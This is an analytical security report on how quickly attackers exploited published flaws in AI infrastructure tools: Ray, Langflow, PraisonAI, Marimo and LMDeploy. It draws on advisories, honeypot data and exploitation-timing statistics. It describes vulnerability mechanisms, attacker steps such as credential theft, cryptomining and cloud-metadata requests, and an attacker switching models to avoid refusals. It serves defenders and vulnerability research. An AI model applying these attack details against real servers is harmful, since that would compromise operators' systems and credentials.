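The group used Ray's own scheduling to run its software on every machine in a cluster, then used compromised clusters to attack others. It mined cryptocurrency with about 60% of a cluster's processors to make the owner less likely to notice, and it shut down miners installed by rival criminals. It also had a tool for overloading websites. Comments in the group's code suggest that a language model wrote much of it.

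One compromised cluster had more than a thousand machines, which would cost over $3 million a year to rent. Another server gave access to 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets. The attackers also took the password to a company's production database.

Removing the group's files from hosting sites only slowed the group down. GitLab deleted its account on November 5 after a report from Oligo Security, but by November 10 the group was using GitHub. GitHub blocked it on November 17, and it had a new account within two hours.

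Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, compared with a few thousand in early 2024. The count includes an unstated number of honeypots, and the exposed servers were not necessarily compromised. Ray's growing use could explain part of the increase, and publicity about the first campaign may have led defenders to set up more honeypots. Still, 20 months after widespread news coverage, the number of real clusters attackers could reach had probably grown a good deal.

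### How much publication helped the attackers

The earliest known attack came before Bishop Fox's advisory and Protect AI's module, so it can't have relied on either. It happened eight days after Bishop Fox's private report to Anyscale, but there is no sign that the report leaked, and the attacker would not have needed a leak. Ray normally accepted jobs without a login, so an attacker could have learned of the weakness by using the software. Bearchell's separate reports also suggest that the weakness was easy to notice. MITRE's case study fits this evidence, since it starts with scanning and does not include MITRE's technique for searching published analyses.

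It is less clear how publication affected attacks after November 2023. The first mining software that Oligo Security noticed dates from 12 weeks after the advisory, so publication may have attracted more criminals. But the researchers examined only what was still on the clusters in early 2024, and miners from the previous autumn might have left no trace.

There is direct evidence that the ShadowRay 2.0 attackers used published work. Lumelsky and Elbaz thought the code used to break in looked familiar, searched for it, and found that it came from public proofs of concept for ShadowRay. But the code probably saved the attackers little work. One of the researchers who found the weakness said in Dark Reading's *Critical Vulns Found in Ray Open Source Framework for AI/ML Workloads* that an attacker needed only network access and basic knowledge of the programming language Python. The publicity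 may have helped criminals more than the code did, by showing them that AI clusters were valuable and often open. That is a guess, since none of the attackers has explained their choice of target.

Withholding the advisory would have done little to protect operators, because attackers were already inside some clusters before it came out. The bigger problem was that the warning reached attackers more easily than operators. An attacker needed only to read one web page or copy one piece of code, while a typical operator relied on alerts from a tool that left out disputed flaws and would have had to find the same page by chance.

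### A login that operators have to switch on

By late November 2025, Anyscale had added the login it promised two years earlier. In Ray 2.52.0, an operator can require a token, a secret code that users must send with each request. The company left this off by default and said it planned to turn it on in a future release.

That led to a second dispute. On November 26, the security company VulnCheck issued a new CVE number for the default setting, crediting the researcher Jonathan Leitschuh. Its advisory, *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration*, gives the problem a severity score of 9.3. VulnCheck withdrew the number within a week at MITRE's request because, according to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the setting was not a vulnerability under Anyscale's security model and the new number conflicted with the 2023 one. A GitHub-reviewed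 advisory on the same problem, *Ray's New Token Authentication is Disabled By Default* (2025), was still available in February 2026, so an operator could find the setting rated critical in one database and rejected in another. In August 2026, the 2023 record was still marked as disputed, with an added note that users of version 2.52.0 and later can choose to require a token.

A separate flaw in Ray got much faster treatment. *CVE-2025-62593* (2025), from Spain's cybersecurity agency INCIBE, describes how a malicious website could run code on the computer of a developer who visited it while using Ray. This weakens Anyscale's original argument, because an operator would assume a developer's own computer is safe, yet the attack reaches it through the browser. Anyscale accepted this one as a flaw and fixed it in version 2.52.0. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reports that CISA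 added the flaw to its KEV catalogue on August 17, 2026, and gave federal agencies three days to install the fix or stop using the software.

The weakness behind both ShadowRay campaigns was not in the KEV catalogue in May 2026, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), a copy of the record on a tracking site. One reason may be that CISA had no patch it could order agencies to install. An agency that installed version 2.52.0 to meet the August deadline would have fixed the browser flaw, but outsiders could still have submitted jobs to its cluster if they could reach it and nobody had switched on the token.

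## Langflow: from advisory to attack in 20 hours

Many Ray operators never received a warning, because their tools left out a weakness that Ray's makers disputed. The Langflow flaw, which security researcher Aviral Srivastava reported in February 2026, was undisputed. GitHub added the advisory to its reviewed database on March 17, which allowed Dependabot to alert developers. The first known attack came 20 hours later. Even operators who acted on the alert at once could not fix the flaw by updating to an official release, because as late as March 26 none contained a working fix.

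### Running code from strangers

Langflow lets people build AI applications by dragging components onto a canvas and connecting them. A simple chatbot might have one component that takes a visitor's question, another that looks up documents, and a third that sends both to a language model. Users don't have to be programmers, but a component can contain Python code, which the Langflow server runs when it assembles the workflow.

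Like Ray, Langflow is meant to run its users' code, which is reasonably safe while only trusted people can supply that code. Someone who can send code to a server without logging in can do whatever the server's own program can do, including reading and changing its files, leaving themselves a way back in, and trying to reach other machines on the same network. Langflow servers also tend to hold database passwords and keys for companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, because the workflows need them. As with the key that MathGPT exposed, a stolen key still works after the server is repaired, until somebody replaces it.

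The flaw, CVE-2026-33017, was in a feature for sharing workflows. An owner can make a workflow public and share a link that lets anyone use it without an account. The server is supposed to run the owner's saved version, but it also accepted a complete replacement from the visitor and ran that instead, including any code in it. Levin (2026) explains this in *depthfirst Finds Unauthenticated RCE in Langflow*, written for the security company depthfirst. Srivastava's own account on HackerNoon traces the option to Langflow's editor, where logged-in users may want to test changes before saving them. The public feature had the same option but did not check who was using it.

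GitHub rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, and NVD rated it 9.8. Nobody seems to have published a count of the servers at risk. In *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), the main account of the attacks, Sysdig infers that there are many from Langflow's more than 145,000 GitHub stars. Users star projects they like or want to remember, so the figure is a better measure of interest in Langflow than of installations.

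### From report to federal deadline

The dates below come from Srivastava, Sysdig, and the record kept by GCVE (2026), a European vulnerability database. Times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 10 | Date on depthfirst's public description of the flaw |
| February 25 | Srivastava reports the flaw privately to Langflow |
| March 10 | Langflow's maintainers reply and add a fix to the public code |
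| March 16 | The maintainers publish an advisory in Langflow's own repository |
| March 17, 17:22 | GitHub reserves the CVE number |
| March 17, 20:05 | GitHub publishes the advisory in its database |
| March 18, 16:04 | Sysdig's honeypots record the first attempt |
| March 18, 20:55 | An attacker starts copying a honeypot's settings |
| March 25 | CISA adds the flaw to its KEV catalogue |
| March 26 | Researchers show that release 1.8.2 is still vulnerable |
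| April 8 | Deadline for US federal agencies to act |

The Hacker News dates the report February 26, a day later than Srivastava does. Srivastava waited about two weeks for a reply and sent reminders. The maintainers added the fix the day they responded, but then closed the advisory without publishing it. Srivastava persuaded them to reopen it, arguing that without a CVE number Dependabot could not warn anyone and other projects could not track the problem. The maintainer in charge acknowledged being new to the process.

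Leaving the advisory unpublished would have been worst for operators. Anyone who followed Langflow's public code could already see the fix, but most operators don't follow it and would have had no reason to install it quickly.

### What the attackers did

Sysdig, which sells security monitoring for cloud systems, put vulnerable copies of Langflow online as honeypots across several cloud providers and regions within hours of the advisory. In the 48 hours after the advisory, attacks came from six internet addresses.

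The first four addresses appeared within 35 minutes of one another and sent identical code that only confirmed the attack worked. Sysdig thinks they probably belonged to one operator. The requests came from a common open-source scanner that uses templates describing flaws to test many machines. Its official collection had no template for this flaw, so the operator had probably written one or obtained it privately.

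A fifth address used custom scripts to look through the server's files, then tried to install another program, which the sixth address was already hosting. The sixth address took the most data. At 20:55 UTC, 24 hours and 50 minutes after the advisory, it began copying the server's settings, which in a normal installation include its keys. It then searched for databases and configuration files and read the ones that held passwords. Both addresses sent their results to the same machine. Sysdig suspects a single operator here too, though two attackers may have shared tools. The six addresses could therefore be the work of as few as two people.

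Sysdig's title refers to "compromised" AI pipelines, but the stolen data came from Sysdig's own decoys, and the report does not identify a real victim. CISA's listing on March 25 officially confirms that attackers had used the flaw, but it is weaker support than it seems because CISA does not describe its evidence, and its additions to the CVE record link to Sysdig's report. CISA lists the flaw's use in ransomware attacks as unknown.

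### Whether the advisory was enough

Sysdig writes that no public proof of concept existed at the time and concludes that attackers built their exploits using only the advisory's description of the flaw.

The second part of that claim is doubtful, because the advisory contained a proof of concept. The copy in OSV's *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026), last changed 11 minutes after publication, has a proof-of-concept section with step-by-step instructions and code that worked in all six of the finder's test runs. Elsewhere in its report, Sysdig makes the narrower claim that GitHub had no proof-of-concept repository, which may well be correct. Srivastava's separate write-up, *CVE-2026-33017*, is dated March 19, the day after the first attack.

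The case is therefore good evidence that an advisory with working code is enough for an attacker, but it can't show whether a description without code would have been enough. The scanner's operator still had to adapt an example that attacked one machine so that it could test thousands. This would presumably take an experienced person, or an AI model that writes code, a few hours at most.

There is better evidence than timing that this operator had read the advisory. The operator labelled the scan with the flaw's CVE number, which did not exist until 17:22 UTC on March 17, less than 23 hours before the first attempt. The CVE Program did not publish its record until March 20, so someone who knew the number on March 18 had most likely got it from GitHub's advisory or a copy of it. The attack code also resembles the advisory's example in small ways that the flaw did not require, such as how it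 names a variable, though many programmers write that way.

The label doesn't prove that the operator first learned of the flaw from the advisory. Levin's post, dated February 10, five weeks earlier, describes the same flaw and outlines an attack. The post may have appeared, or changed, later than its date suggests, because Levin writes that Langflow contained the flaw "until recently", yet the maintainers did not add the fix to the code until March 10. If the date is right, a usable description was public for five weeks without any known attack. That would mean where an analysis appears matters a good deal, since many people and automated tools watch GitHub's database and far fewer watch one company's blog.

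Criminals could also have found the flaw themselves, as three researchers did. Srivastava and Levin appear to have found it separately, and Ori Lahav of the data security company Rubrik reported the same weakness in an advisory published in June. Nobody has reported an attack from before March 17, but Sysdig's honeypots were not running then.

The scanner's operator seems unlikely to have known about the flaw before the advisory, because someone who already had a working attack would have hurried to use it. The 20-hour delay fits somebody who read the advisory, wrote a template and then started scanning. That explanation fits less well if the operator was scanning elsewhere from the first hour and took most of a day to reach Sysdig's machines, which Sysdig's data can't rule out.

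Attackers could also have found the flaw in the repaired code, which had been public for eight days. Comparing it with the old version would have shown that the maintainers had removed the visitor's option to supply a workflow, which makes the flaw easy to identify. The CVE label suggests that the scanner wasn't based on the repaired code either, but it isn't evidence about other attackers, who may have been more discreet.

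The 20-hour figure depends on where the count starts. Srivastava dates the advisory in Langflow's own repository to March 16. If that is a UTC date, someone watching the repository had 40 to 64 hours before the first recorded attempt. GitHub's database is still the sensible starting point for most operators, because their tools use its data.

Sysdig compares its finding with figures from the Zero Day Clock, a project that tracks exploitation times. The median time to exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to hours in 2024, and 80% of public exploits appeared before the official advisory. This last figure is hard to reconcile with Sysdig's argument, because an advisory can't be the source of an exploit that came before it. Langflow may therefore be a less typical case than Sysdig suggests. Defenders have the same practical problem either way, because organisations take a median of about 20 days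 to install a patch, according to Sysdig.

### Which release contained the fix

Installing patches faster would not have helped Langflow's users at first. GitHub's March 17 advisory listed every release up to 1.8.1 as vulnerable and named no fixed one. SecurityWeek's *Critical Langflow Vulnerability Exploited Hours After Public Disclosure* reported that 1.8.1 contained the patch. The Hacker News instead pointed to a development version of 1.9.0, a test build that most companies would hesitate to use for real work.

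Then release 1.8.2 came out, with notes that mentioned a fix for the flaw. Both GitHub's database and NVD treated 1.8.2 as safe. The maintainers' own advisory gave 1.9.0 as the first fixed version, but they had not released it yet.

Engelberg and Ouzan (2026), researchers at the software company JFrog, report in *Langflow CVE-2026-33017* that version 1.8.2 was still vulnerable. After failing to find the fix in the release's code changes, they ran the public proof of concept against the standard Python package and the official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the program. It worked on both, but failed on a later development build of 1.9.0. The maintainers confirmed that 1.9.0 was the version with the fix and quickly updated the entry in GitHub's database.

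Lahav's advisory, published on June 16 in CIRCL's *GHSA-V5FF-9Q35-Q26F* (2026), describes the same weakness in the same feature under a new number, CVE-2026-48519. It lists everything up to 1.9.1 as vulnerable and 1.9.2 as fixed. The first repair may have been incomplete, or the maintainers may have published an old report late and listed too many versions as vulnerable. The program's steps during Lahav's test, as traced in the advisory, closely match those in Srivastava's advisory, so Lahav may have tested code from before the repair.

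| Release | Published status | Best available evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8.1 | Fixed, according to SecurityWeek; vulnerable, according to OSV | Vulnerable |
| 1.8.2 | Fixed, according to its release notes and NVD | Vulnerable in tests by Engelberg and Ouzan |
| 1.9.0 and 1.9.1 | Fixed, according to the CVE record; vulnerable, according to CIRCL's copy of the June advisory | Uncertain; a late test build of 1.9.0 resisted the public attack code |
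| 1.9.2 | Fixed | Nothing to contradict this |

So 1.9.0 is the right answer for CVE-2026-33017, while an operator who wants to be safe from both reports needs 1.9.2 or later.

The confusion was worst for careful operators. Someone who read the release notes, upgraded to 1.8.2 and checked the version against NVD would have concluded that their server was safe, while attackers with working code were already scanning. On March 25 users asked the maintainers for a Docker image of 1.8.2, which they thought was safe, and the maintainers soon supplied one. It is unknown how many people relied on 1.8.2 or whether attackers broke into any of their servers.

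In its March 25 entry, CISA told US federal agencies to apply the maintainers' instructions by April 8, or to stop using Langflow if they couldn't. CISA's additions to the CVE record link to the release page for 1.8.2 and label it a patch. An agency that followed the link would have installed a vulnerable version and could have reported that it had met the deadline. At the time, Engelberg and Ouzan recommended uninstalling Langflow and using a nightly build, which developers generate automatically each day from unfinished code.

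Some of the errors lasted. A November 2026 copy of GCVE's record gives 1.9.0 as the fixed version in its text, but the NVD version range in the same record still ends just before 1.8.2. A scanner that relies on NVD may therefore still fail to flag a server running 1.8.2. GitLab's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) still listed no solution in mid-May, although 1.9.0 had probably come out by then.

Operators could protect any version of Langflow by taking it off the open internet or putting a login in front of it, switching off public workflows, and replacing every key the server had held. Sysdig also recommends monitoring what a server does, since a Langflow program that starts reading password files and sending data to an unknown machine is suspicious regardless of the flaw behind it. Sysdig sells this kind of monitoring, but its argument is sound when no patch exists. Companies that had put Langflow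 behind their own login before March 17 were at much less risk.

### The earlier flaw and the search for similar ones

CVE-2026-33017 was the second flaw of its kind in Langflow. The first, CVE-2025-3248, was in a feature that checked whether code was valid. The server ran some of the code to check it, without requiring the sender to log in. Sunkavally (2025) described the flaw for the security company Horizon3.ai in *Unsafe at Any Speed* on April 9, 2025, after release 1.3.0 had included a fix. Sunkavally published the full details because somebody else had already published an exploit. CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue in May 2025.

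The maintainers fixed it by requiring a login for that feature. They did not remove the underlying cause, which was that untrusted users' code could reach a part of the program that ran it without isolation. According to Srivastava, nobody checked the other routes to that part.

Srivastava found the second flaw by starting from the first. When examining a project, Srivastava reads the past fixes to see what the developers regard as a vulnerability, then looks for the same pattern in places they missed. In Langflow, Srivastava compared the feature that builds workflows for logged-in users with the one that builds them for the public. Both accepted a workflow from the person making the request, but only the feature for logged-in users checked who that person was.

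The maintainers could not fix this flaw by requiring a login, as they had for the 2025 flaw, because public workflows have to run without one. They had to stop the public feature from accepting workflows, so that it would run only what the owner had saved. A maintainer who thought of the 2025 flaw as a missing login would have had little reason to check a feature designed to work without one.

Levin found the same flaw in a different way. Ordinary scanning tools flag every place where a program runs code it has received. Langflow is designed to run code, so most of these flags are false alarms. The depthfirst system traced which of those places a person could reach without logging in. Levin does not mention starting from the 2025 flaw, so the evidence that one publication led to the next comes only from Srivastava.

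Srivastava's method uses only the code, the earlier advisory and the fix, which are all public, so a criminal can read them too. The KEV listing also confirms that attackers exploited the earlier flaw. No one has documented an attacker discovering a Langflow flaw this way, though reading public material leaves no trace. The March 2026 advisory made such a search easier by including a table comparing the two flaws and explaining why the first fix had not covered the second. Developers also need that information because it shows them where else to look.

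More flaws turned up in the same part of the program. Besides Lahav's report, an IBM bulletin describes CVE-2026-10560, which lets someone without a login read information about workflows while the server is building them, or cancel them, if they have the right identifier. This is much less serious than letting an attacker run code, but it suggests that the public feature needed a full review after the first report. Maintainers can check all the nearby code before they publish each advisory, though a slow review leaves users exposed for longer.

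Attackers kept using the 2025 flaw long after its successor had begun to get more attention. In *Langflow Exploited to Build Custom DDoS Gafgyt Botnets*, published on July 14, 2026, 15 months after Sunkavally's post, Cashdollar (2026) reported for the internet company Akamai that attackers were using the flaw to install a version of Gafgyt. Gafgyt is an old family of programs that makes compromised machines flood websites with traffic until they stop responding. The developer of this version had removed everything unrelated to flooding, including the cryptocurrency mining that was common on Ray clusters, and had written a non-standard cipher to hide the program's communications.

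Cashdollar suggests that the attackers wanted the servers' processing power and fast connections, so they apparently had no interest in AI itself. Cashdollar also suggests that teams often set up tools like Langflow as experiments, without the firewalls and update routines that protect the rest of a company's systems. Cashdollar does not say how many servers the attackers had taken over. Release 1.3.0 or later would have stopped this attack, so there must be enough older installations to make the effort worthwhile.

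Attackers are likely to keep exploiting the newer flaw for a similarly long time. GCVE's record for CVE-2026-33017 includes a score from EPSS, a forecasting system that estimates the chance that somebody will try to exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. On November 11, 2026, almost eight months after the advisory, the score was 96%.

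## Lesser-known AI software: LMDeploy, Marimo and PraisonAI

Operators of AI tools much less popular than Langflow cannot count on attackers overlooking a published flaw. In April and May 2026, Sysdig, whose honeypots had recorded the Langflow attacks, watched decoys of three smaller tools. Somebody tested or attacked each decoy within 13 hours of the tool's maintainers publishing an advisory.

### What happened to the decoys

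PraisonAI is an open-source framework for getting several AI agents to work together. Its package included an older server with the login switched off. Anyone who could reach that server could list the owner's agents and start them. They could not choose the task, because the server ignored their message and ran the workflow the owner had saved. *CVE-2026-44338* (Clark, 2026), a report for the same company, dates the advisory to 13:56 UTC on May 11 and the first request aimed at the flaw to 17:40, 3 hours and 44 minutes later.

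The request came from a scanner that made two passes eight minutes apart, each with about 70 requests in 50 seconds. The first pass looked for files and pages left open by mistake on any kind of website, and the second looked for AI agent software. The scanner requested the decoy's list of agents, received it, and requested it again half a minute later, but did not go on to start a workflow. Clark thinks its operator was recording vulnerable machines to return to with other tools. That is plausible, but the scanner identified itself as "CVE-Detector", and a researcher counting exposed servers could have sent much the same requests.

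What a criminal could have done next depends on the owner's workflow. Starting it repeatedly would run up the owner's bill with a model provider. If the agents can write files or send messages, they would do so on each run. The caller could also read the workflow's results, according to the maintainers' advisory, which The Hacker News (2026) summarises. An outsider who can only start a workflow could therefore obtain private data, such as when the workflow summarises company documents.

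Marimo is a notebook program in which data scientists write code and see its results on the same page. It can also open a command line on the server in the user's browser. Marimo's comparable features checked that the user had logged in, but the command line did not, so a stranger could run commands on the server. Sysdig's *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026) describes a single attacker, who connected 9 hours and 41 minutes after the advisory about this flaw came out on April 8.

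The attacker first ran a short script to confirm that the flaw worked, and disconnected after nine seconds. Two minutes later they returned and looked around by hand, apparently mistyping a command. In a third session, which lasted less than three minutes, they opened a settings file containing realistic but fake credentials, including keys to an Amazon cloud account, and then tried to read everything else in the folder. They had the credentials 13 minutes after first connecting. More than an hour later they came back to read the file again and looked at the list of past commands, perhaps to check whether a rival had been there. They installed nothing. Another 125 internet addresses scanned the decoys in the first 12 hours, but none used the flaw.

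LMDeploy, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, is a toolkit for running models that accept pictures as well as text. A user can send the web address of a picture for the server to fetch. The server did not check where the address led, so an outsider could make it send requests to machines on the owner's internal network, which outsiders normally cannot reach. This kind of flaw is called server-side request forgery.

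Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) reports that the first attempt against the decoy server came at 03:35 UTC on April 22, 12 hours and 31 minutes after GitHub added the advisory to its main database. The attacker sent ten requests in eight minutes. The first went to the cloud provider's internal service that issues a machine's temporary credentials. Others tested for databases and administrative pages on the same machine, checked whether the server could contact the outside world, and tried a function that disconnects the machines in a cluster from one another. The attacker also switched between two models, which Sysdig takes as a sign that they knew some models refuse suspicious input. There is no sign that they got anything of value from the decoy, but on a real server the first request could have given them access to the owner's cloud account.

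Of the three attackers, only the one who targeted Marimo took anything. The PraisonAI scanner confirmed a weakness, and the LMDeploy attacker explored what a weakness could reach. The table adds Langflow, where the first visitors also only confirmed that their attack worked. Somebody copied a decoy's settings about five hours later.

| Software | GitHub stars | Advisory to first attempt | What the visitor did |
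|---|---|---|---|
| PraisonAI | 7,100 | 3 h 44 min | Confirmed the weakness |
| Marimo | 20,000 | 9 h 41 min | Took decoy credentials |
| LMDeploy | 7,800 | 12 h 31 min | Looked for credentials and internal services |
| Langflow | 145,000 | 20 h | Confirmed the weakness; a theft followed |

The median of the four times is 11 hours and 6 minutes, halfway between Marimo and LMDeploy.

### Whether obscurity helped

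The visitors reached the least popular of the four tools first and the most popular last. Four cases are too few to show that obscure software attracts attackers sooner, but they are evidence against the idea that obscurity delays attacks by several days.

Someone who already scans thousands of addresses for dozens of flaws needs only one more template to add another, and adding a tool with few users takes no more work than adding a popular one. The scan will find fewer machines, but those machines may be valuable. Sysdig notes that model servers like LMDeploy usually run on machines with expensive graphics processors, and that these machines often have broad access to the owner's cloud account. A company can't avoid such scans by keeping quiet about which software it uses, because the scanner's operator has no particular target and tries every address. MITRE recommends that defence against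 attackers who research their target.

Obscurity may still reduce the number of attackers. Six addresses attacked the Langflow decoys in 48 hours, while Sysdig saw only one use the Marimo flaw, but over just 12 hours, so the comparison is rough. EPSS scores, which forecast exploitation, are better evidence. The Marimo flaw's score fell from about 96% at the start of June to 38% on October 16 (GCVE, 2026), while Langflow's was still 96% in November. These scores are forecasts rather than counts of attacks, but they are consistent with attackers trying a new flaw in a small project at once and then losing interest sooner than they would with a better-known one.

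The ranking by stars is rough because a notebook program with 20,000 stars might run mostly on laptops that outsiders can't reach, while a server toolkit with fewer stars might run mostly on publicly reachable machines.

### How much weight the 11 hours can bear

All four times come from one company, which benefits when customers believe that patching is too slow. It published these cases because they were fast, and there is no matching list of AI tools whose decoys nobody attacked. If there had been eight decoys and four had not been attacked, the median for all eight would be more than 20 hours, by an unknown amount.

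Most flaws attract no confirmed attack. The *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026), from the security company Rapid7, counts just over 18,100 serious flaws that became public in 2025 and finds confirmed exploitation that year for 146 of them, or 0.8%. That average probably understates the danger for flaws like these four, which attackers could all reach over a network without a login or any action by a user. According to Rapid7, half of the flaws that attackers exploited in the first quarter of 2026 were of this kind. A separate rate for AI software would be more useful, but nobody seems to have published one.

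The result also depends on what counts as an attempt. Without the PraisonAI scan, which may not have been hostile, the median of the other three is 12 and a half hours. If only thefts count, the only cases left are Marimo, after just under 10 hours, and Langflow, after almost 25.

The choice of starting point makes a bigger difference. LMDeploy's maintainers published the advisory in their own repository on April 18, three days before it reached GitHub's main database and about three and a half days before the first recorded attempt. Sysdig counts from the later date because there is no simple way to search the advisories in individual repositories. That is fair for timing attackers who follow the main database, but the LMDeploy decoy went online only after April 21, so it could not have recorded any earlier attempts. Using repository dates for both LMDeploy and Langflow raises the median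 of the four to between 25 and 37 hours, depending on the hour at which Langflow's advisory appeared, which is uncertain.

An attacker may have reached a real server before the decoy, so the first attack may have come earlier than the record shows. But the figure is for the first attempt on any of several machines spread over different cloud providers, so a particular company's server would on average be attacked later.

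The KEV catalogue offers a partial check. CISA listed Langflow's flaw in March and Marimo's on April 23, two weeks after the Marimo attack. As with Langflow, the Marimo listing is less independent than it looks, because the material CISA added to the record, as GCVE reproduces it, links to the Sysdig post about the decoys. LMDeploy's flaw was not in the catalogue on April 22, but that means little because the first attempt was only hours old. PraisonAI's status is unclear, and a scan that only confirms a weakness would be little reason to list it anyway.

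It is unclear whether the Marimo attacker had a published exploit to work from. Sysdig writes, as it did of Langflow, that no public proof of concept existed and that the attacker built the attack from the advisory's description. NVD's entry for the flaw labels that advisory as containing an exploit, but NVD may apply the label loosely, since it gives the same one to Sysdig's own post, which came out after the attack. The question matters less here than for Langflow, because an attacker needed hardly any code to use an open command line. An advisory that said only which feature lacked a login check would have been enough.

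### Other measurements of time to exploit

Figures for software in general run from less than zero to several weeks. Rapid7 reports that the median time for serious flaws fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5.0 days in 2025, and the mean from 61.0 days to 28.5. Flashpoint, which sells a vulnerability database, puts the mean at 745 days in 2020 and 44 days in 2025, according to Black Hat MEA's *From 745 days to 44*. The lowest figures come from the Zero Day Clock, cited in Sysdig's Langflow report, whose *Methodology* has a yearly table that puts the median at 68 days for flaws numbered in 2022, half a day for 2024 and zero for 2025.

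| Measurement | Starts | Ends | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four AI tools | Advisory in GitHub's main database | First attempt on a decoy | Median 11 hours, 2026 |
| Rapid7 | Publication | CISA adds the flaw to KEV | Median 5.0 days, mean 28.5 days, 2025 |
| Flashpoint | Disclosure | First observed exploitation | Mean 44 days, 2025 |
| Zero Day Clock | Publication in NVD | First sign of confirmed exploitation | Median 0 days, mean 21 days, 2025 |

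Marimo's time to exploit depends on which events are used to measure it. The attack came 9 hours and 41 minutes after the advisory was published, but 9 hours and 45 minutes before the CVE Program published its record at 17:16 UTC on April 9. Rapid7's method, which measures from the CVE record to the KEV listing, gives a time to exploit of two weeks.

The second result makes the Marimo flaw look like a zero-day, a flaw that attackers use before anyone has announced it, although the attacker had an advisory to read. This happens often enough to affect the statistics. The research company VulnCheck found that almost 30% of the flaws it newly listed as exploited in 2025 were attacked on or before the day their CVE records came out. Its researcher Patrick Garrity explains in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* that some of these flaws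 had a public advisory before the attack and a CVE record only afterward.

The Zero Day Clock's figure for the same thing in 2025 is 54%, compared with VulnCheck's 30%, even though the project takes most of its dates from VulnCheck. The figures differ because they cover different groups of flaws. VulnCheck counted the 884 flaws of any age that attackers were first seen exploiting in 2025, while the clock counts 483 flaws with a 2025 number. Both percentages come to about 260 flaws, so they probably describe largely the same ones. The rest of VulnCheck's total presumably includes many older flaws, since some attacks start years after an advisory.

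The Zero Day Clock probably exaggerates how steeply the time has fallen, because its data are biased at both ends. Jericho (2026) argues in *Zero Day Clock* that almost nobody tracked exploitation systematically in 2018. CISA launched its KEV catalogue only in November 2021, so if a KEV entry's date is the only evidence of an attack, a flaw from 2018 gets a time of more than 1,000 days even if criminals used it in its first week. Jericho works on Flashpoint's database, a commercial rival to the free data the clock uses, but the criticism doesn't depend on that. In March, Jericho also found two different definitions on the clock's website, one ending when an attack happens and the other when an exploit becomes available. The version the project checked in May uses only the first, although it still takes about a fifth of its dates, mainly for older flaws, from published exploit code.

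The average time from a flaw's publication to its first exploitation is too low for recent years because it leaves out attacks that haven't happened yet, as Zero Day Clock's *The Signatories* acknowledges. For example, a flaw from early 2026 that criminals first use in 2028 cannot be counted in the 2026 average until then. By August 2026, the average for the year had fallen to minus 23 hours. Gerlach (2026), in *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock*, wrongly argues that missing late attacks can pull the average towards zero but cannot make it negative. If attackers exploit one flaw three days before publication, a second on the day of publication, and a third 60 days after, the true average is 19 days, but the measured average is minus 1.5 days until the third attack happens.

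Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* reports that Sergej Epp of Sysdig created the clock, so it does not independently support the honeypot findings either.

Even so, Flashpoint, Rapid7 and the clock all show the time getting shorter. Rapid7's comparison is the most careful because it applies one rule to two adjacent years, though flaws from 2025 had less time to reach the catalogue than those from 2024. These figures can't show whether attackers exploit AI software faster than other software, because they cover large mixed groups and the four decoy cases are a selection of fast ones. The 11-hour case shows how quickly an attack can come when a flaw is easy to exploit and an advisory explains it.

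### How long a typical operator is exposed

Sysdig's Langflow report gave a median patching time of about 20 days. If the first attack attempt comes 11 hours after the advisory, a server patched at 20 days stays open to attack for about another 19 and a half days.

Estimates of patching time vary widely. Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches gives a median of 43 days for flaws in the KEV catalogue, up from 32 the year before, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*. Yet in a survey described in Cloud Security Alliance's *Over 80% of Organizations That Miss 24-Hour Patch Window Report Security Incidents*, 9% of organisations reported fixing serious flaws in running systems within 24 hours, and another 74% within one to seven days. People who answer a survey may describe their usual target or their best-run systems, while a measurement of all systems would include forgotten ones. AI tools that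 a research team installed for an experiment are more likely to be forgotten.

The next table applies the 11-hour figure to each estimate. The last column converts exposure into a risk, assuming that after the first 11 hours, an attacker able to use the flaw reaches a given server at random, on average once every 30 days. That rate is invented, because nobody has published a real one. If *E* is the exposure in days, the chance of at least one break-in is 1 − e^(−*E*/30).

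| Time taken to patch | Exposure | Share of the delay | Chance of a break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 13 hours | 54% | 2% |
| 7 days | 6.5 days | 93% | 20% |
| 20 days | 19.5 days | 98% | 48% |
| 43 days | 42.5 days | 99% | 76% |

The attackers' speed makes little difference to these results. If they took five and a half hours instead of 11, an operator who patches in 20 days would be exposed for another five and a half hours. Patching in 10 days instead would cut that operator's exposure by 240 hours. The alternative median of 25 to 37 hours would noticeably change only the table's first row, where a patch within a day would arrive before the attackers did. The attackers' exact speed therefore matters mainly to organisations that can already patch within a day or two.

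The number of attackers matters more. If a tool's obscurity raised the average wait before an attack from 30 days to 120, the chance of a break-in over 19.5 days would fall from 48% to 15%. But an operator cannot measure this benefit and could lose it whenever one criminal decides to scan for that tool.

A 20-day delay is less dangerous for flaws that take more skill to exploit. Among flaws first exploited after disclosure, attackers began exploiting 12% within a day of the patch, 29% within a week and 56% within a month, according to Google figures quoted by Gerlach. At those rates, between 29% and 56% of such flaws would be under attack by the time a typical operator had patched.

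### What shortens the exposure

Few organisations can test and install a new release in 11 hours, but most can block outside access to a server much faster. The quickest response to such an advisory is therefore to block access first, then install the fix, and then replace the credentials the server held. Blocking access also works before a fix exists. Langflow's users had no fix at first, and Clark points out that the newest PraisonAI release was still vulnerable when the advisory appeared.

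Operators can do this only for software they know about. An inventory should list each AI tool and its version, whether outsiders can reach it, which credentials it holds, and who may switch it off at night or at a weekend. The version alone may not be enough. PraisonAI's flaw affected only people who ran the older server program, and the sample configuration file opened that program to every network with the login off and without warning. The Marimo post lists version 0.20.4 and earlier as vulnerable, but the official record covers everything before 0.23.0, so someone running a version in between could have wrongly thought they were safe.

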